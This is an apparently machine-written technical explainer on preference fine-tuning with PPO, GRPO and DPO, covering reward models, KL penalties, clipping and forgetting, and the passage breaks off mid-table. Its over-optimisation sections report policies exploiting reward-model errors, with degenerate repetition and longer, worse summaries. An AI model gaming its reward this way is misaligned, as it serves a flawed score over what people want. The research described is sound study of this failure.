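# Preference fine-tuning with PPO and DPO, and how to limit catastrophic forgetting

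## From human comparisons to a training objective

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training that uses comparisons between answers to change how a language model responds. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A training algorithm then uses thousands of these judgements to make answers like the better ones more probable. The two best-known algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples answers from the model and scores them, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the comparisons.

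PPO and DPO both change the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute every output. The same weights produce polite refusals and French translations, so an update aimed at one can damage the other. When the damage is large, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Many developers fine-tune a small set of added weights instead (LoRA, or its memory-saving variant QLoRA), partly in the hope that the model will forget less. Whether it does depends first on the quantity that PPO and DPO both optimise.

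### Origins

Learning from comparisons began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to score with a formula, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips, fitted a scoring function to their choices, and used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise the score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour.

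Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the untuned model's in 86 to 88% of cases. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, possibly because raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

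In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarisation with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT to follow instructions of all kinds, using what became the standard three stages. They trained the model to imitate example answers, fitted a scoring model to comparisons, then optimised the first model against the scores with PPO. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

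### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). To write an answer, software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $T$ tokens:

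$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. Answers of several hundred tokens have extremely small probabilities, so training code adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

The symbol $\pi$ stands for *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the model being trained, the situation is the prompt, and the action is the answer.

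Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which changes the probabilities it assigns to tokens. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment made for one prompt generally shifts the probabilities for others too.

### The usual order of training

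In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting *base model* tends to continue text rather than answer questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name, followed by text about internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

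The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote many of these examples, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. SFT raises the probability of each token in each example. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this method does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from the choice of one synonym over another.

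Preference training follows SFT and works on whole answers. It also uses examples of worse answers, which SFT lacks. Lambert describes a further stage in current practice, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for domains such as mathematics where answers can be checked. In 2022, the stages after pretraining took little computation. According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, SFT and PPO together took about 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. The share of computation spent after pretraining has grown since then, mostly because of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

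### Where preference pairs come from

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. These pairs originally came from human raters. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

Rankings and choices have an advantage over numerical scores. When Ziegler and colleagues tried a scale from 1 to 10, they found that good raters used it differently from one another and that scores drifted as the policy's answers changed. Comparisons are still noisy. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

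A language model can also do the rating. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes the prompt for such a rater. The prompt contains a conversation, two candidate responses, a single principle to judge them by, and an instruction to answer only A or B. The resulting labels have the same form as human ones, so the rest of the training does not change.

Users are the third source. On Arena, a public platform that Lambert mentions, people compare anonymous answers from two models side by side. A chat product can also collect comparisons by occasionally showing two answers to one question. A thumbs-up on a single answer is less useful, because a method that trains on pairs also needs a worse answer to the same prompt.

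### From choices to scores

Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how raters choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

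The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, since only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

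This assumption is strong. Because each answer gets a single score, the model averages over raters who disagree and cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). The assumption also implies that errors vanish once the gap between two scores is wide enough. But raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random.

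A *reward model* supplies the scores. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust its weights to minimise the following loss over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

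If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores one point lower. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice. This strength is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order drive most of the change. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs to give the contractors' example answers an average score of zero.

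The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other raters, which is not far below the rate at which raters agreed with each other. But some of the errors are systematic. When raters improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues gave the better version the higher score only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy trained to maximise such a score may learn to write longer summaries, whether or not people want them.

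### The objective that PPO and DPO share

Both methods therefore aim at a high reward and a small distance from where the policy started:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that only the policy varies, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed. PPO tries to maximize this expression by sampling answers and scoring them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the same expression analytically to derive a loss that needs no separate reward model.

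When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in an experiment that used an automatic score for positive sentiment as the reward, the policy produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty's strength. Mild optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation lowered human approval while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

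The penalty is a *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters because the sum weights each answer by its probability under the first. The objective above puts the policy first. Most of the field, including Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this *reverse KL*. *Forward KL* puts the reference model first.

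Take a prompt with two possible answers, to each of which the reference model gives 50%, and a policy that moves towards the first:

| Policy's probabilities | Reverse KL (policy first) | Forward KL (reference first) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

As the probability of the second answer approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, whereas reverse KL levels off at about 0.69. This is because reverse KL averages over the answers the policy produces, and the policy almost never produces the second one. Reverse KL becomes very large when the policy often gives answers to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, so it is good at discouraging gibberish. It also discourages the loss of alternatives, but the penalty is limited. With $\beta = 0.1$, dropping the second answer altogether adds a penalty equal to 0.07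 points of reward, which any larger gain in reward outweighs.

What $\beta$ does is easiest to see from the policy that maximises the objective exactly, which has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 80%, and their rewards are 2 and 1. With $\beta = 10$, A's probability rises only to 22%. It reaches 40% at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one gives almost all the probability to the answer with the highest reward, even if that reward is mistaken.

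The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling all rewards changes this optimum in the same way as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for one summarisation dataset and 0.03 for another. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so for their style tasks they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a target of 6 or 10 nats.

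### Prompts that no comparison covered

Both terms of the objective, the reward and the penalty, are averages over the training prompts in $D$. The value of the objective therefore stays the same even if the policy's answers to other kinds of prompts change completely.

Preference fine-tuning also changes how a model handles inputs unlike most of its training data, often for the better. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code. But it often replied in English to prompts in other languages. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models on Reddit posts, and the models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

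But Ouyang and colleagues also found that, after plain PPO training, their models did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. The same kind of update to the same weights produced both the skill at French instructions and the decline in French translation. The comparisons do not distinguish between these two changes, and a KL penalty computed on the same prompts cannot do so either.

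## How PPO turns a reward into weight changes

The objective is the average reward over answers that the policy produces. There are too many possible answers to compute this average exactly, so PPO estimates it from samples. In each iteration, the training software samples a batch of answers from the current policy, scores them, estimates which tokens did better than expected, and adjusts the weights in a few small steps. It then repeats the process with the updated policy.

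Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Similar earlier methods took one step per batch and then needed fresh samples, because taking several steps on the same batch often produced destructively large changes to the policy. PPO makes several steps per batch workable, which matters for language models because generating answers is slow.

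### Sampling and scoring

For InstructGPT, each iteration used 512 answers. The whole run used about 256,000 answers to 31,000 different prompts, so there were about 500 iterations and each prompt came up roughly eight times. This stage needs only prompts, not human labels. Each time the policy samples a token, the software stores the probability the policy gave that token, because the weight update uses it.

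The reward model then takes each prompt with its complete answer and outputs one score. Its scores are unpredictable for answers cut off by the length limit. The usual solution, which Lambert describes, is to score only the answers that end properly and give the others a fixed penalty. The PPO pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) instead subtracts a constant from the score of any answer that reaches the limit.

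### The penalty on each token

The KL penalty enters at this point, as a deduction from the reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets out the usual arrangement, in which every token carries its own share of the penalty and the last token also receives the score:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

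Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The logarithm, called the log-ratio, is positive when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does.

For example, with a $\beta$ of 0.05, a three-token answer might have a score of 2.0 and log-ratios of 2, 2 and 4. The log-ratios sum to 8, so the policy gives this answer about 3,000 times the probability that the reference model does. The total penalty is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which leaves a reward of 1.6. The three tokens receive rewards of −0.1, −0.1 and 1.8. In practice, a sum of 8 would usually be spread over hundreds of tokens. A $\beta$ of 0.05 is realistic. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used it for most runs and lowered it to 0.0325 for larger reward models, while Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

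The log-ratio of one sampled token is only an estimate of the KL divergence, which is an average over the whole vocabulary. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) explains that storing the whole distribution at every position takes a lot of memory, and compares several estimates that need only the sampled token. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 30% and 70%, and the reference model gives them 60% and 40%. The true KL divergence is then 0.184.

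| Estimate | If the policy samples A | If the policy samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | −0.69 | 0.56 | 0.184 |
| Log-ratio, with negative values set to zero | 0 | 0.56 | 0.392 |
| Half the squared log-ratio | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.182 |
| Bregman estimate: $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1 - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.184 |

The plain log-ratio estimate of the KL divergence is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though a KL divergence never is. Setting negative values to zero reduces the noise but more than doubles the average in this example. The Bregman estimate is also right on average and is much less noisy.

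The choice of estimate seems to matter only modestly. Sun and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model using these four estimates, and got win rates between 46.7% and 49.0% against an older OpenAI model, with language models as judges.

### From one score to a credit for every token

A reward of 1.6 could be good or bad, depending on what the policy usually gets on that prompt. It also doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. PPO handles both problems with a *value model*, which reads a partial answer and predicts how much reward the rest will bring. The *advantage* of a token is the reward that followed it minus the reward the value model predicted. PPO updates the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

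One way to estimate the advantage is to look a single token ahead. Let $V(s_t)$ be the prediction just before token $t$. Once the policy has written the token, its reward $r_t$ is available and so is a new prediction, $V(s_{t+1})$. The prediction error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. For language models it is almost always 1, because the score applies to the whole answer.

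*Generalised advantage estimation* adds up these errors from token $t$ to the end of the answer and gives less weight to the more distant ones. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed it in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights shrink. In the three-token example, suppose that the value model predicts 1.0 before the first token, 1.4 before the second and 0.9 before the third. The prediction errors are then 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9, and the advantages depend on $\lambda$ as follows:

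| Token | Reward | Prediction before it | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Second | −0.1 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| Third | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the value model's prediction. The second token gets 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3. This gives the right update on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisy because it depends on everything the policy happened to write afterwards. With $\lambda = 0$, the same token gets −0.6 because the value model's prediction fell right after it. This is less noisy, but any mistake in the value model directly affects the update. More samples can average out noise but cannot correct such a mistake. Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common default for language models.

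After each batch, training also updates the value model to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. In many implementations, moving a prediction past a set limit in one iteration doesn't reduce the loss any further. Ouyang and colleagues started the value model as a copy of the reward model and used 6 billion parameters for both, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models had trained less stably, which made them poor starting points for a value model, and they would have needed far more computation.

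### The clipped objective

The software now has an advantage for every token in the batch. It splits the batch into smaller pieces and takes one gradient step on each. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio between a token's current probability and its stored one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

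The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights during the update, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch. PPO then maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

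Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy sampled it and now has 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. That value stays the same if the probability rises further, so the token contributes no gradient to the update. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.3. The gradient remains and pushes the probability back down.

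All tokens share the same weights, so a step that favours one token can also raise the probability of another that has a negative advantage. PPO still corrects such increases when they are large, because it leaves a token out of the update only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction.

Clipping doesn't strictly limit the ratio, though, because updates for other tokens can keep changing a token's probability even when its own gradient is zero. The range is also relative, so a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before clipping sets in, while 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Lambert points out that this can hold back rare but important tokens, such as a key step in reasoning. DAPO, a later variant for reasoning models, sets a higher upper limit for this reason.

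The PPO paper compared clipping with the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and several versions of a KL penalty averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The KL penalties in this comparison measured distance from the policy that generated the latest training data, while the penalty used for language models measures distance from the reference model.

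### Two limits on different distances

*Back to Basics* (2024) distinguishes the old policy in PPO's ratio from the reference policy. Clipping restrains each iteration's movement away from the old policy, which generated the current batch, while the KL penalty restrains total drift from the frozen reference model.

Clipping alone lets the policy drift far from where it started, because each iteration sets the permitted range around the latest policy. A token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each iteration is 6 times as probable after 10 iterations and 95 times as probable after 25. InstructGPT's training had about 500 iterations. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts, because it compares the policy with a reference model that doesn't change.

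The KL penalty can't stop a single bad update. The software computes it once per batch and includes it in the rewards, which stay fixed during the gradient steps. If a step moves the policy too far, the penalty doesn't rise until the next batch.

Like the KL penalty, clipping applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't protect other abilities either.

### Four models in memory

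A complete PPO set-up holds up to four models in memory:

- the policy, which training changes
- the value model, which training also changes
- the reward model, which stays frozen
- the reference model, which stays frozen

The old policy doesn't need a fifth copy, because the stored token probabilities are enough.

At 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes, so four such models take about 56. The two models being trained need several times more memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Sun and colleagues report that full PPO training of a model this size took eight A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, while their LoRA version ran on two.

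### When the score rises and quality falls

The reward model only approximates human judgement, and PPO trains the policy to produce whatever that model scores highly. *Reward over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the score rises while quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this in summaries, and Gao and colleagues measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than people could provide, so they used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against those models while tracking the gold score.

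The gold score first rose with the policy's distance from its starting point and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula describes the curve, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The formula implies that the gold score returns to its starting level at a KL divergence about 7.4 times that of the peak, whatever the constants. If quality peaks at 10 nats, the gain is gone by about 74 nats.

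Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given distance, a KL penalty raised the imitation model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that set-up, stopping earlier would apparently have worked as well. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones and peaked at about the same distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. It is less clear how the amount of preference data shifts the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the dataset's size but did not find an explicit law for its effect, so developers still have to find the peak by testing.

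One remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during a run, using new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those from a policy trained with a fixed reward model. Retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks. Another option is to avoid a learned reward where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Lambert considers over-optimisation much less of a problem there.

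Over-optimisation and forgetting both tend to grow as a policy moves away from its starting point, but they are different failures. Over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward and affects the behaviour the reward was supposed to improve. Forgetting affects abilities the reward never measured, and it can happen even with a perfect reward model. The InstructGPT models that got worse at reading comprehension under plain PPO are an example of forgetting, because raters still preferred their answers to GPT-3's. If a model's summaries become longer and worse but it translates as well as before, it is over-optimised and has not forgotten. New human judgements on the kind of prompts used in training can detect over-optimisation, but detecting forgetting requires tests of older skills.

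### GRPO and the use of PPO today

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, removes the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose one of four answers to a math problem is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so even the correct steps in a wrong answer get −0.58. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

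GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. It usually moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, so the penalty acts at every gradient step. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and some versions leave that division out.

GRPO assigns credit less precisely than PPO, but it saves memory and training effort because it has no value model. Lambert writes in his September 2026 edition that research has not established best practices for training value models from language models. GRPO also suits tasks with checkable answers, where it is natural to sample many attempts at one problem. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, GRPO needs only the policy out of PPO's four models (policy, value, reward and reference).

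The full version of PPO is still in use. Tülu 3, an open set of models from 2024, was trained with it on tasks with checkable answers. VAPO, a later method for reasoning models, brought back the value model and trained it in advance. Lambert reads its results as a sign of promise for value models. Researchers also still take PPO as a starting point. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares its own algorithm with PPO, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a replacement for PPO's clipping.

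Apple's foundation models and the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 instead used variants of mirror descent policy optimisation. Companies keep many training methods private, so it isn't publicly known how common PPO is in commercial models. The public record does suggest that PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO inherited, is now more widespread than the full four-model setup.

In practice, clipping and the KL penalty have also come to limit change less. According to Lambert, developers often run PPO and GRPO with a single gradient step per batch. The ratio is still 1 when they compute that gradient, so clipping has no effect. Tülu 3 used four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. DAPO, by contrast, takes 16 gradient steps per batch. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL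 penalty.

Neither limit described above applies to a run with one step per batch and no KL penalty. How far the policy moves then depends on the size and number of its steps. Training on its own answers also tends to keep the changes small.

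## How DPO turns preference pairs into weight changes

PPO estimates the shared objective from samples, which DPO doesn't need. *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the known formula for the policy that maximises this objective. It rearranges the formula to express an answer's reward in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give that answer. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, with the same kind of loss used to train a reward model, and don't need a separate reward model or value model.

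### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the best policy for a given reward, this time with its normalising constant $Z(x)$ written out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why no other policy does better, substitute this formula into the objective for a single prompt:

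$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

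$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is

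$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big], \qquad u(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $m$ is the *reward margin*, and $u(y)$ is the log-ratio of a whole answer. DPO uses the same loss as reward models but replaces each answer's score with $\beta$ times its log-ratio, which is called the answer's *implicit reward*.

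Dropping $Z(x)$ does not affect the result. In an earlier example, the reference model gave answers A and B probabilities of 20% and 80%, and their rewards were 2 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A about 40%. The implicit rewards of that policy are 0.70 for A and −0.30 for B. Each is 1.30 lower than the original reward, but the difference between them is still 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, in general, an implicit reward can match any reward function up to an added amount that depends only on the prompt, and that this amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

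### What one training step does

For each pair, the training code runs the policy over both answers and adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. It does the same with the reference model. Because that model never changes, the code can compute its values once, before training starts.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −48. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen to −42 and the rejected one's has fallen to −50. The log-ratios are now +3 and −2, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 − (−2)) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

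The gradient of the loss shows what the next step will do:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient. The term in brackets is the direction that raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the update and, as with a reward model, is largest for pairs ranked in the wrong order.

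| Margin $m$ | Loss | Strength $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DPO weights a pair less as its margin widens, which helps keep training stable. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that weighted every pair equally could keep lowering the log-probabilities of rejected answers indefinitely. In the DPO paper's experiments, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

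The weighting is also the only place where $\beta$ restrains the policy, since the loss has no separate KL penalty. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight shrink sooner, though never to zero. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the weight falls to 0.05 when the two log-ratios differ by about 6 nats, compared with about 30 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so it can be positive even when the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. For example, the reference model might give log-probabilities of −60 for the chosen answer and −48 for the rejected one. If training moves them to −55 and −53, the margin is 1.0 and the loss is only 0.31, but the policy is still about seven times more likely to write the rejected answer.

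### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The first pair would have the same loss if both log-probabilities fell, the chosen answer's from −45 to −47 and the rejected one's from −48 to −55. The log-ratios would then be −2 and −7, which still differ by 5, so the margin would again be 0.5 and the loss 0.474. But training would have made the chosen answer seven times less likely, instead of 20 times more likely as in the first version.

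The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so other answers must have gained what these two lost. The loss has no term for those other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for a drop in the chosen answers' average log-probability while the loss is also falling. They consider it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

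To find out how simple a setup can still lower the chosen answer's probability, they trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt per run, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
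|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly forms of "Yes", also "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

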